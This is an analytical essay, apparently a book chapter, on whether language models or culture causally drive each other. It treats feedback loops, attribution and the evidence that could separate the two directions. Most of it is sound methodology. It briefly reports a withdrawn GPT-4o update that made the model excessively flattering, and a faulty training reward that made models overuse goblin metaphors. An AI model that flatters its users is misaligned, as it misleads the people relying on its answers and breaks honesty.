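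*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) takes a similar approach to physical systems in which influences take time to travel. In such systems, a cycle appears instantaneous only when the description leaves out time. (Kalinin, a materials scientist, credits a language model, Fable 5, with helping to formalise the paper.) He grants that cyclic models are still legitimate as coarser descriptions. Language models and people clearly meet his condition that influences take time, since training a model takes weeks or months.

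### Which came first

Culture came first in the loop as a whole, because people wrote for thousands of years before language models existed. But this doesn't help much in deciding whether models or culture came first in a particular change, such as the spread of talk about boundaries.

For a particular change, researchers could in principle find out whether the model or the culture changed first, but the order may hardly matter. Suppose a little-read self-help book gives the culture a one-off push of 0.01, and a developer gives its model a one-off push of 1 in the next round. Over all later rounds, the book adds 0.0125 to C, while the developer's push adds 0.5, forty times as much, even though it came second.

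The answer can also depend on when a researcher's records begin. By the tenth round, M and C have both changed many times, and each has values from before and after any given value of the other. A researcher whose records begin just before a new model comes out will see the model change first, while one whose records begin a year earlier may see the writing that the model learned from. Priority in time is therefore well defined for two events, but much less useful for comparing two things that keep changing.

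### Changing one side from outside

Setting M by hand means replacing the first equation with a chosen value and leaving the second unchanged. C is then 0.4 times that value plus v, so each extra unit of M adds 0.4 to C. Ni (2026) reaches the same result for a loop of the same form in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. The effect is the same as if influence ran only from models to people, because culture can no longer change M once M is fixed.

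Setting C by hand is just as straightforward, and each unit increase in C raises M by 0.5. So both directions of influence have a definite size, without anyone first having to decide which side is "the" cause.

It matters what setting M by hand means in practice. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) stress in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a causal model makes predictions about the world only once someone specifies which real actions count as which interventions in the model. A developer that corrects every new model to a chosen leaning, whatever the web contains, has more or less set M by hand, and raising that leaning by one unit raises C by 0.4. A developer that adds some training examples and then lets later models keep learning from the web has changed u, and raising u by one unit eventually raises C by 0.5.

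In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger (2021) argues that some systems in equilibrium have two incompatible causal models, one for when a variable is fixed and one for when it is left to vary. A bathtub shows how that could happen. In *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020) analyse a tub with water running in at a constant rate and out through a drain. Widening the drain doesn't change the outflow in the long run, because the water level falls until the outflow matches the inflow again. But if someone holds the level constant, a wider drain does let more water out.

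Real developers probably fall somewhere between holding M fixed and letting it change freely. Weinberger's later paper, *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025), points out that feedback mechanisms such as those in the body don't keep the quantity they control constant. A developer that tests its models once a year and partly corrects any drift also lets M vary somewhat, so M's effect on C should lie between 0.4 and 0.5.

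The economist Stephen LeRoy raises a more basic objection. In *Reconsidering Causation* (2024), he rejects setting by hand a variable that the model determines, because this changes the model under study. He allows changes only to variables determined outside the model, such as u and v. On his account, one variable inside the model has an unconditional effect on another only if the effect is the same whichever outside variable changed the first one.

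The loop fails that test. Raising u by one unit raises M by 1.25 and C by 0.5, so C rises by 0.4 per unit of M. Raising v by one unit raises M by 0.625 and C by 1.25, so C rises by 2 per unit of M. The effect of models on the culture therefore appears to be either 0.4 or 2, depending on whether u or v is raised.

But the value of 2 is misleading, because v moved people directly and the models mostly changed in response. LeRoy also recognises conditional causation, the effect that remains when the interfering outside variable is held constant. If v is held constant, only u can move M, and the effect is 0.4 again, so someone who refuses to set M by hand can still get the same number. This applies LeRoy's idea beyond his own results, since he leaves open whether his analysis extends to two-way systems.

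### Loops that never settle

Each trip round the loop returns a fifth of the push that entered it, so the effects fade. A stronger loop may not settle. If the equations are M = aC + u and C = bM + v, each trip multiplies a push by ab. Ni shows that the equations have a single solution whenever ab is not 1, but that a process moving in rounds converges on it only if ab lies between −1 and 1.

Keep a at 0.5 and suppose people respond much more strongly, with b at 2. Then ab is 1 and every push comes back whole. The equations require M to equal itself plus u + 0.5v, which is impossible unless the two pushes happen to cancel. With b at 3, the equations have a solution again, but a strange one. Although u and v are both positive, C comes out at −8. A culture that started at zero would never get there, because each round would push it further up. (This is the same kind of tipping point as the one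 for trust in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.)

Timing can also determine whether models and culture settle at the solution. Suppose people react against their models, with b at −4, so that ab is −2. The solution is 0.5 for M and −1 for C. If people and models take turns, each response overshoots and the swings get wider. If both adjust continuously and at the same speed, they settle at that solution, even though the two equations are the same.

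Nonlinear feedback loops can have several equilibria. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that a cyclic model may have no solution or more than one, and that a model with exactly one solution may no longer have exactly one after an intervention.

Imagine a loop in which public criticism, R, holds the models back:

M = C − R + u

C = M + v

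R = M

With u and v at 1, M is 2, C is 3 and R is 2. If someone holds criticism at 1, M has to equal C and C has to equal M + 1, but no values satisfy both. M and C would instead climb by 1 every round, so the question of where the culture would settle has no answer.

Attribution is difficult for a different reason when the system has several stable states. If people adopt a framing wholesale once models lean far enough towards it, a tiny early push could decide which framing wins, as in the theory by Wei and colleagues. We could still say that the push made the difference, but its size would tell us almost nothing about the size of the change.

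Changing one side and observing the other is still meaningful. Even when ab is 1.5, setting M by hand has a definite effect on C. A change in u also has a definite effect after any given number of rounds, but that effect never settles at a final total.

### Where a change originated

In a loop that does settle, it's possible to trace C back to its sources. Solving the equations gives

C = 0.5u + 1.25v

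When u and v are both 1, C is 1.75, of which 0.5 comes from the developer's input and 1.25 from the culture's own input. Both figures include feedback through the loop. If models stopped learning from the culture but people kept learning from models, M would be 1 and C would be 1.4. The closed loop therefore adds 0.35 to C, of which 0.1 comes from the developer's input and 0.25 from the culture's.

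If people ignored the models completely, C would be 1. So 0.75 of the culture's leaning reaches people through models, although only 0.5 originated with the developer. The other 0.25 began with people, went into a model's training data, and came back in its answers. For that part, the model both mirrored the culture and changed it.

| Question about the loop, with u and v at 1 | Answer |
|---|---|
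| How much does C rise for each unit of M set by hand? | 0.4 |
| How much of C traces to the developer's own input? | 0.5 |
| How much of C traces to the culture's own input? | 1.25 |
| How much of C would disappear if people ignored models? | 0.75 |
| How much of C would disappear if models ignored the culture? | 0.35 |

These answers don't conflict, and they don't all have to add up to 1.75, because they answer different questions.

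The origin of a change depends on what counts as outside the loop. The developer's input includes the preferences of its raters, who also live in the culture. Suppose their preferences supply 0.2C of that input, and the company's independent decisions supply the remaining 0.65. This makes the loop stronger, because the culture now affects the model through the raters as well as the web. M and C don't change, but the amount of C that traces to the company falls from 0.5 to about 0.36, and the other 1.39 traces to the culture.

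The two calculations describe the same world and differ only in that the raters' preferences are outside the loop in the first and inside it in the second. A critic could also ask where the company's "independent" decisions came from. The culture's own input has the same problem, since a therapist who recommends boundaries may have picked up the idea from a chatbot.

The attribution also depends on the choice of baseline. When we trace 0.5 of C to the developer, we compare its actual input with an input of zero. If the realistic alternative was a rival company with an input of 0.6, this developer's choices added only 0.2. So the origin of a change is well defined only once someone has specified what lies outside the loop and what the alternative was.

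### The case that the arrow is missing

The best-known argument that priority depends on the question comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1953 described a way to derive a causal order from a set of equations. Blom and colleagues restate and extend his method and apply it to the bathtub. The method is to find the smallest group of equations with as many unknowns as equations, solve it, substitute the answers into the remaining equations, and repeat. Variables solved earlier can cause those solved later. The method assigns no order among variables that have to be solved together.

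In the loop, u and v come from outside. Each equation contains both M and C, so neither equation can determine M or C on its own. Simon's method therefore places u and v before M and C, but doesn't order M and C relative to each other. If someone fixes either M or C from outside, that variable comes before the other.

Blom and colleagues have a simpler example, an equation that sets the temperature of a room equal to the reading on its thermometer. Whichever of the two is determined outside the equation causes the other. A model in which the reading causes the temperature would be odd for most rooms, but it would fit one where someone used the reading on a broken thermometer to control the heating.

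A model's answers might match opinion polls because its developer keeps adjusting it to fit the public, or because the public has come to agree with it.

This is a strong argument against saying that M is prior to C without further explanation. But someone who asks what would happen to people's writing if developers changed their models has already said what to fix, so Simon's method gives a definite order.

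The argument is harder to answer for someone who knows only the algebra. The same two equations can be rearranged as C = 2M − 2u and M = 2.5C − 2.5v. The solution is the same, but if these versions described the mechanisms, each unit of M set by hand would add 2 to C, not 0.4. Algebra can't show which version is right, because that depends on which equation describes how companies train models and which describes how people come to write as they do.

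The rearranged version would also diverge over time instead of settling at 1.75, because each trip around its loop would multiply a push by 5. Ni describes methods for linear models that use this difference in stability. When the loops in a system don't overlap and the random influences meet certain conditions, only one of the candidates that fit the data is stable.

A related argument is that a system at rest doesn't show how it got there. Someone who sees only that M is 1.875 and C is 1.75 can't tell whether the loop produced both numbers, whether people ignored models, v was 1.75, and models learned from people, or whether developers chose 1.875 without looking at the culture and people followed. A hidden trend could also have moved both the raters and the public. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) develops diagrams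 for systems with such hidden common causes.

But a shortage of evidence is different from a lack of an answer. In the second story, changing the models would do nothing to the culture, and in the third it would do something. The stories disagree about a fact. (How to find out which is right is a question for the next section.)

Kalinin makes the stronger claim that, for systems at equilibrium, the causal arrow "is not hidden by the equilibrium description; it is erased by it". His main example is the law connecting the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, which has no direction until an experimenter decides which quantity to change and which to solve for. While the gas is still adjusting, one quantity drives another, but the final relationship doesn't show which one did.

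Kalinin also discusses a reply from Judea Pearl, whose methods underlie much of this work. Pearl argued that researchers can go down to a more detailed level, where every mechanism has a direction. Kalinin agrees, and says that this level is the process as it unfolds in time. Models and culture have such a level, because developers trained a model on particular dates using particular pages, and the daughter read its answer before she wrote her reply. Those events would still have happened in an order even if a poll in 2030 found that models and people had agreed for years.

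### Are "culture" and "model values" too vague?

Vagueness about the culture's leaning may be a more serious problem than the loop itself. The equations treat the leaning as one number, but there are many ways to raise that number, and they may affect models differently.

Suppose culture, C, is the average of what people write in public and what they say in private, and a model, M, learns only from the public part, rising by 0.5 for each unit that public writing rises. If both parts rise by one unit, C rises by one and M by 0.5. If only public writing changes, it must rise by two units to raise C by one, which raises M by 1. If only private talk changes, C can rise by one without any change in M. The effect of "the culture" on models is therefore 0.5, 1 or 0, depending on which part of the culture changed.

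In 2004, the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines pointed out that the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up. The same problem applies to model values (M). A developer could raise M by making its models mention boundaries more often or argue for them more persuasively, and readers might respond only to the arguments.

Many particular claims about causal priority are well defined if they use narrow variables. "The share of new forum replies about ageing parents that advise setting limits" is much easier to change and measure than "the culture", and one model's answers to a fixed list of questions are a clearer variable than "model values". But the claim that models as a whole are prior to culture as a whole is still not well defined, because no single intervention would count as changing either of them.

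### When the parts don't add up

The two equations assume that the inputs add, but influence between people and models may not work that way. Suppose talk of boundaries would rise by 2 if only models promoted it, by 3 if only the rest of the culture did, and by 10 if both did. People might ignore an odd piece of advice from a chatbot but take it seriously once their friends had started saying the same thing.

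The models' contribution to the 10 could be either 2 or 7. Models alone produce 2, but removing them from the full situation lowers the total from 10 to 3, a difference of 7. The same calculations for culture give 3 and 8. Neither pair of figures adds up to 10, since the two lower ones total 5 and the two higher ones total 15.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation that can also settle cases like this. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could arrive. Models add 2 if they arrive first and 7 if they arrive second, so their Shapley share is 4.5. The culture's share is the remaining 5.5 of the total of 10.

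Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. For instance, the shares must add up to the total, contributors who always add the same amount must get equal shares, and one who never adds anything must get nothing. These are reasonable requirements for dividing money. But neither side alone produced the extra 5 that appears only when both are present, and Shapley's rule splits it equally for fairness. Splitting it in proportion to what each side does alone would give total shares of 4 and 6. No experiment could show that the true share is 4.5 rather than 4, because both rules are based on the same outcomes in all four situations.

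The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic argument against such shares in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974). He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, it's fair to measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. In the same way, he argues, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

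Scientists often ask instead how much of the variation between individuals goes with each cause. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on the population. In the two equations, u's share of the variation changes with the population even though the mechanisms stay the same and the inputs simply add. If every community uses the same few models, u is the same everywhere and accounts for none of the differences in C, yet 0.5 of C in each community still traces to u. If u and v vary independently, u accounts for about 14% of the variation when their standard deviations are equal and 80% when u's is five times v's.

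Lewontin's alternative is to record what happens under each combination of causes. For talk of boundaries, that means reporting 0 with neither side, 2 with models alone, 3 with the rest of the culture alone and 10 with both. If models stopped promoting boundaries now, such talk would fall by 7, from 10 to 3, assuming the change is reversible.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors, which makes the real difficulties harder to see. In the loop, the same mistake would be to confuse the developer's input of 1 with its effect of 0.5 on C. The criticism is a good reason to measure both, but it doesn't provide a way to assign each cause a share of the change.

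In 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober separated the question of how much each cause contributes to an effect from the question of which cause makes more difference. When gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, we can say how much each contributes, because each force has its own size and the two add together. We cannot do this for the effects of genes and environment on height, because neither would produce any height without the other. We can still ask how much difference a change in one of them would make, but the answer depends on what it is changed to.

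Whether shares exist depends on how models and culture combine. In the two equations, their effects add, so 0.5 can be traced to u and 1.25 to v once the boundary and the zero point are fixed. In the example with 2, 3 and 10, the effects don't add, so there are no such shares. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest that at least some real influence is closer to the second case. Many of their writers kept a suggestion if it seemed true enough, so the assistant's influence depended partly on what people already believed.

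### How biologists argue about two-way causes

Biologists have long argued about causes that run both ways. In 1961, Ernst Mayr distinguished the immediate causes of a trait, such as the hormones that make a bird migrate, from its evolutionary causes, such as the advantage migration gave the bird's ancestors. In a 2011 article in *Science*, Kevin Laland and colleagues argued that this distinction encourages people to think of causation as running in only one direction. Organisms also change the environments that then shape their evolution, a process the researchers call reciprocal causation.

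Dairy farming is a familiar example. People who kept cattle had milk, which gave an advantage to adults who could digest it. As more adults could digest milk, keeping cattle became more worthwhile. No single answer to whether farming spread the genes for digesting milk or the genes spread farming covers the whole history.

Erik Svensson replied in 2018 that biologists had long studied reciprocal causation, for example in predators and prey that evolve in response to each other, and that existing mathematical methods could handle it. Thomas Dickins and Robert Barton had earlier defended Mayr's distinction, arguing that feedback doesn't erase the difference between how a trait works and why it evolved.

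The dispute is mostly about emphasis and whether evolutionary theory needs an overhaul. Both sides accept that farming affected genes and that genes affected farming. Lewontin held this view and still rejected assigning each cause a share of the result. In a 1983 essay, he described organism and environment with a pair of equations in which the rate of change of each depends on the present state of both. Much like the loop in time, this system has definite effects in both directions, but there is no general fact about which side has causal priority.

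### Loops that change what they measure

In work from the 1980s and 1990s, the philosopher Ian Hacking described a loop that doesn't fit so easily into two equations, which he called a looping effect. He argued that classifying people can change them. People learn what others expect of someone with a diagnosis such as multiple personality, and some come to behave differently. Experts then have to revise their description of the condition, which can change people again.

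If he's right, the numbers in the equations for the loop between models and culture may not stay the same. The decline of "delve" once people knew it as a sign of ChatGPT may be an example. If the same thing happened to talk of boundaries, and the 0.4 in the second equation fell to −0.1, a unit of the developer's input would lower C by about 0.1, although the developer had done nothing differently.

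One reply is that researchers should improve the causal model rather than give up on causes. They could add a variable for how strongly people associate the framing with AI, and let the 0.4 depend on it. The effect of AI models would then be specific to a time and a set of conditions, like most effects in social science.

Other philosophers have questioned whether looping makes human categories special. Rachel Cooper argued in 2004 that a category can be a proper object of science even when classification feeds back on it. Muhammad Ali Khalidi argued in 2010 that non-human kinds can also change in response to classification, as dogs have through selective breeding. Language models may be another example. When Tice and colleagues added text about how AIs behave to a model's training data, it behaved differently in the role of an AI.

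A change of meaning is harder to deal with. In one decade, "boundaries" might mean refusing to be insulted by a parent, and in the next it might mean not visiting. C would then not measure the same thing throughout, so there would be no clear answer to how much models had changed it. Researchers could code the advice itself, for example whether a reply tells the daughter to keep helping her father. That measure is stable, but it may leave out whatever was new in how people thought about the subject.

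### Which claims survive

Causal priority holds up best when it is defined by intervention. Whether changing models would change culture, and whether changing culture would change models, both have definite answers even in many loops that never settle, provided the variables are narrow enough for someone to change them. Priority in time is also still defined, but knowing which change came first reveals little about how much either side mattered. The origin of a change is well defined when the loop settles and someone has specified what lies outside it and what the alternative was. Each side's share of the total is defined only where the contributions add, and there is little reason to expect advice and opinion to combine that way.

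No single ranking of models above culture, or culture above models, would settle every question about which influenced the other. The claim that models changed how people write about ageing parents therefore needs more detail. One version is that fewer forum replies in 2028 would advise setting limits if developers had trained their models from 2023 onwards to give duty and boundaries equal weight, and had let later models go on learning from the web. That claim is either true or false, however many times models and culture influence each other. The rival claim, that models only mirrored the culture, would then mean that the replies would have been much the same with that training.

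## What evidence could separate the two directions of influence?

Even if models influence how people write about ageing parents, records of what models and people wrote may not reveal the size of that influence. To measure it, researchers need a change in the models that people's writing didn't cause.

### Why a simple comparison gives the wrong number

In the two-equation example, people pick up 0.4 of the models' leaning and models pick up 0.5 of the people's. A hypothetical study covers thousands of separate communities, each with its own models, where the developer's input (u) and the culture's own input (v) vary independently and by equal amounts. If researchers record the models' leaning, M, and the culture's leaning, C, in each community and fit a straight line that predicts C from M, the slope is 0.72, nearly twice the true effect of 0.4.

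The slope is too steep because M varies for two reasons. C differs by 0.4 per unit of M where the difference comes from u, but by 2 where it comes from v and the models are mostly following people. The fitted line averages the two ratios, weighting each by its share of the variation in M, which is 80% for u and 20% for v:

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.72

Economists call this simultaneity bias. Predicting M from C has the same bias and gives 0.78 instead of 0.5. Adding more communities would make the 0.72 estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. As Ni explains, a bigger sample shows the pattern in the data more clearly but doesn't help us tell apart explanations that predict the same pattern.

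Dates help only if the culture's own input in each round is unrelated to its input in the round before. Researchers could then compare each new model with the writing that followed it and get 0.4. But therapists who recommended boundaries last year are probably still recommending them. Their earlier advice is in the new model's training data and their current advice is in the new writing, so talk of boundaries would rise together in the model's output and the new writing even if nobody listened to the model.

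### Accidents that work as tracers

Suppose instead that a training fault adds one unit to u in a randomly chosen half of the communities. In that half, M is on average 1.25 higher and C is 0.5 higher. Dividing 0.5 by 1.25 gives 0.4, the true effect of M on C. People still influence models everywhere, but the culture's own input is the same on average in both halves, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

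Statisticians call such a change an instrument. Here, researchers can use it to trace influence that began in the models. To measure influence from people to models, they need a change that begins with people and reaches models only through people's writing, such as an unexpected bestseller.

OpenAI unintentionally created a promising tracer. Its article *Where the goblins came from* explains that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward meant for good answers had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the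 word was nearly 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other settings.

It's hard to think of a cultural trend that would have caused both this faulty reward and a fashion for goblin metaphors, so if podcasters had started describing software bugs as goblins soon after the launch, the models would have been the most likely source.

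A tracer must change the models' answers enough to matter, must not come from the trend under study, and must reach people only through the models, either directly or through other people who picked it up from them. "Delve" is weaker than the goblins on the second condition. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) both note that the word's suspected origin in human feedback is still unproven. If raters rewarded "delve" because it was becoming fashionable around them, the same fashion could have affected podcasters.

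The goblins became a news story, so people who read about them could joke about goblins without ever seeing one in an AI's answer. Only evidence from before the publicity is therefore much use. Comparing users of the Nerdy setting with everyone else would also be misleading, because people who choose that setting may already like fantasy games.

A developer could deliberately create a better tracer by listing 200 pairs of equally good phrases, choosing one from each pair at random, training its model to favour the chosen phrases, and later checking which phrases had spread in unscripted speech. Yakura and colleagues did something like this with "mug" and "cup" in their picture game, but this version would cover a whole population.

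### Why a value is harder to trace than a word

The values a developer rewards in a model often come from the surrounding culture. A developer that rewards talk of boundaries probably does so because its staff or raters already like the idea, and whatever persuaded them may also be persuading everyone else. A reward for mentioning goblins could arise without any such cultural trend.

Values also lack a clear starting point. A strange, almost unknown metaphor stands out when it becomes ten times as common, but a rise from 40% to 42% in the share of forum replies that advise setting limits could have many causes.

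Even if researchers could trace a word's spread perfectly, they might learn little about values, because people may resist new advice more than a new word. The best test would be an accidental change in a model's moral advice that lasted long enough to spread before the developer reversed it. Researchers could then look for both a rise and a fall in the views it encouraged. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. Flattery is closer to a value than the word "goblin" is, but the update was live for only days.

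### Training with and without recent text

Researchers can test culture's influence on models by training two models the same way, one only on text from before ChatGPT's release and the other on later text as well, and giving both the same post-training. If their answers differ by more than answers normally differ between repeated training runs, the later text caused the difference. Tice and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, but they varied the text's content about AI instead of its date.

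Comparing a model trained on old text with one also trained on recent text can't separate the influence of AI-shaped text from that of new human opinion, because recent text contains both. A third model, trained without the recent pages that a detector flags as AI-generated or AI-edited, can help. In an invented example, answers favour boundaries 50% of the time after training on old text, 58% after adding all recent text, and 55% after adding only the unflagged recent pages. The flagged pages account for about three of the eight points. The other five come from pages the detector didn't flag, and the experiment can't show how many of those writers got the idea from a model. The team would also have to replace the flagged pages with human pages of the same kind, because dropping them would otherwise remove many commercial sites.

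Some existing models come close to this design. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions families of models with yearly cut-off dates between 2000 and 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Financial researchers use them to test forecasts, because a model with a 2010 cut-off should contain no information about 2011. Researchers could also use them to measure how much a model's values shift with each extra year of text. If the shifts after 2022 were no larger than earlier ones, AI-shaped text would probably have made little difference so far. Larger shifts would be ambiguous, because public opinion sometimes changes quickly for reasons unrelated to AI.

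Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it in books. A model like this gives a baseline that no chatbot has influenced, provided that no later text gets into its training data.

Keeping modern text out of historical training data is difficult. Scanned books contain library stamps and catalogue notes that modern staff added. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cut-off, correctly identified who was the American president in 1936.

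Post-training can let in even more modern influence, because developers commonly use answers that modern models wrote. The TypewriterLM team accepted an answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words such as "the", came from a source passage published before 1913. But Claude Opus wrote the instructions to go with the first 1,000 answers, and language models helped decide which examples to keep. People reviewed those instructions, but modern taste could still have affected the selection. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a date-limited model of Classical Chinese, reports using a language model to sort its books by date.

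To check the cut-off, Luo and colleagues measured the probability their model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The probability was lower for events after 1913, while a modern Llama model showed no such change. This is a good test for leaked facts, but a modern attitude to family duty has no date attached, so it could leak in without the test detecting it.

To study the loop between models and people, the most useful cut-off for training data would be late 2022. The web has plenty of text from before then, so the hard part would be post-training the model without examples that other models wrote or judged. If that model already favoured boundaries, later models could have got that leaning from people alone. That result wouldn't show whether people later took the idea from models.

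### Tracing an answer to its documents

Instead of training new models, researchers can ask which documents led an existing model to its answer. Influence functions estimate how the answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

influence of document on answer ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g is a gradient, a list showing how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter the probability of that text. H describes how the parameters interact in training. A document gets a high score if training on it changes the parameters in a way that makes the answer more likely.

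In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For small models, the most influential training passages tended to share words with the model's answer. For larger models, they more often shared its theme, which is encouraging for anyone trying to trace a value back to the training data.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's open OLMo models for word-for-word matches with a model's answer, and returns them in seconds. A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer. If the model learned an idea from one page and expressed it in other words, the search will miss that page.

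For the loop, the most useful result would be the total estimated influence of large groups of documents. Researchers could compare the total for all documents from before ChatGPT with the total for later ones, or compare pages that a detector flags with pages that it passes. But a moral leaning probably comes from millions of documents with tiny effects, and small errors in the approximation could obscure those effects.

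Both methods also trace an answer only as far as a document. If the daughter's forum reply helped produce an answer about boundaries, even a perfect trace would lead only to a page that a person wrote in 2024, not to the chatbot she had consulted months before.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark can show that one model learned from another's text. In a common version, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves, and the generating model slightly favours one half. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Whoever holds the key can detect the preference by having the new model write a lot of text and counting the favoured tokens.

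Without the watermark, about half the tokens should come from the favoured half. Assuming the tokens are independent, a share of 51% is two standard deviations above that in a sample of 10,000 tokens, which could be luck, but more than six in a sample of 100,000, where luck is no longer a serious explanation.

In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues fine-tuned models on text from a watermarked model and found traces of the watermark in the fine-tuned models. They could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. In 2025, Sander and colleagues used the same idea to check whether models had trained on the questions in a test.

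A watermark is an unusually clean tracer because no cultural trend would favour the same arbitrary half of the vocabulary as its secret key. It can show that marked text reached the new model, but not that the model's views came from that text. Much of the AI text on the web also has no watermark, or has one whose key is private.

### Records of how a text was written

If writers kept records as they worked, researchers wouldn't have to guess who wrote what. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on AITDNA, a collection of 353 essays and scientific texts by recruited writers, who wrote 95 of them without AI and 258 together with current models. The collection records the share of tokens a model produced in each text, and the median is 77%. Outside research, tools such as Grammarly Authorship can log which parts of a document someone typed and which they pasted.

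Records can also begin too late to show whether AI shaped a text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 manuscripts from the editing company Wordvice, which has both the version each customer sent and the version its editor returned. The company forbids its editors to let AI rewrite anything, so the record of the editing is fairly good, but it doesn't show whether the customer had used a chatbot before sending the manuscript.

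A complete log of the daughter typing her reply would show that she typed every word, but it would not show the model's influence. Researchers would also need to know what she had read in the months before. They could ask volunteers to share their chatbot conversations and later writing, but people who agree may be unusual, and they may write differently when they know someone is watching.

### The drifting baseline

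All of these comparisons need a sample of human writing. Before 2022, researchers could assume that a person had written nearly any text they found. Anderson and colleagues call the loss of that assumption "human-authorship indeterminacy".

Samples written before chatbots are free of AI influence, but they become a less reliable baseline as human writing changes. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, measured how quickly this happens by pretending that language models had arrived just after 2010. They took a widely used method for estimating how much of a collection AI wrote, calibrated it on scientific abstracts from 2010, and ran it on human-written abstracts from later years. The share of sentences it classed as AI-generated rose from 2.3% in 2010 to 15.1% in 2020 because scientists had changed how they wrote, although the true share was close to zero in both years.

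The same team trained a detector on 2010 text, and it correctly identified 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. Another version adapted to the unlabelled text it was classifying, relying on the relative uniformity of AI text, and its rate fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%. When the team trained detectors on 2020 text and ran them on abstracts from 2023 and 2025, the fixed detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the adaptive one did. Nobody knows the true rise, but the earlier simulation supports the lower estimate. Pangram's commercial detector also gave a figure close to the lower one, so a large, regularly updated detector may avoid much of this error for now.

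Newer samples have a different problem, because they already contain the models' influence. Suppose people used some phrase 10 times per 10,000 words in 2021 and 16 times in 2025, and that models caused four of the six extra uses while the other two would have happened anyway. A researcher who compares 2025 with 2021 will attribute all six to models. If the researcher instead uses human writing from 2025 as the baseline, none of the influence will show up. Finding the correct number requires an estimate of how often people would have used the phrase without models, such as one from a synthetic control.

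It's also hard to check whether a person wrote a recent sample without AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of original texts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 8.9%. The flags might be false positives, or the writers might have had unrecorded help from AI. Ren and colleagues say that paying people to write under supervision may be the only way to get verified human text, but they note that paid writing differs from other writing.

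Human writing style also varies in older text. Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 and found false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Professional human editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The detectors were partly measuring polish, so researchers who use one could mistake a change in editing for a change in authorship.

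If people and models keep growing more alike, better detectors won't solve the problem. Ren and colleagues give an upper limit on accuracy for an even mixture of human and AI text:

best possible accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

Here d measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If d fell to 0.2, no detector could be right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So if models influenced people's writing very strongly, that influence would be among the hardest to detect this way.

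### What only developers can check

OpenAI could explain the goblins because it could examine its own rewards. Outsiders have had a harder time explaining other habits of style. *Artificial Epanorthosis* suggests that human feedback is probably the main reason models overuse epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a phrase they just used. But it acknowledges that its measurements can't establish the cause, because they don't compare a model before and after post-training. Only the developer can make that comparison for a closed model, but anyone can make it for an open model if the developer publishes both versions.

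| Record that developers of closed models hold | What it could help to show |
|---|---|
| Versions of a model saved during training | Whether a leaning appeared in pretraining or post-training |
| Raters' choices and reward scores | Whether raters or a faulty reward favoured it |
| Training documents and their dates | How much recent text the model learned from |
| The source of each synthetic example | Whether an older model passed the leaning on directly |
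| Conversation logs | How often users met the leaning, and when |
| Tests that give random users different versions | Whether one version changes what users write later |

The random tests could be the most valuable of these records. If the developer randomly chooses which users get a version that puts more weight on duty, the users' existing views can't explain a later difference between the groups. The developer could look for that difference in what people write in new conversations, before the model answers. This comparison would miss any effect on people who never use the product, such as the columnist who took the idea from a blog, and would understate the effect if users in one group influenced those in the other.

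## Can developers be judged by cultural changes their models helped to cause?

Critics can fairly judge a developer by the difference its choices made to a culture, even if nobody can say how much of the whole change to attribute to it. It is harder to decide whether the change was good, because the people deciding may have taken some of their standards from the models.

### Two ways to justify power

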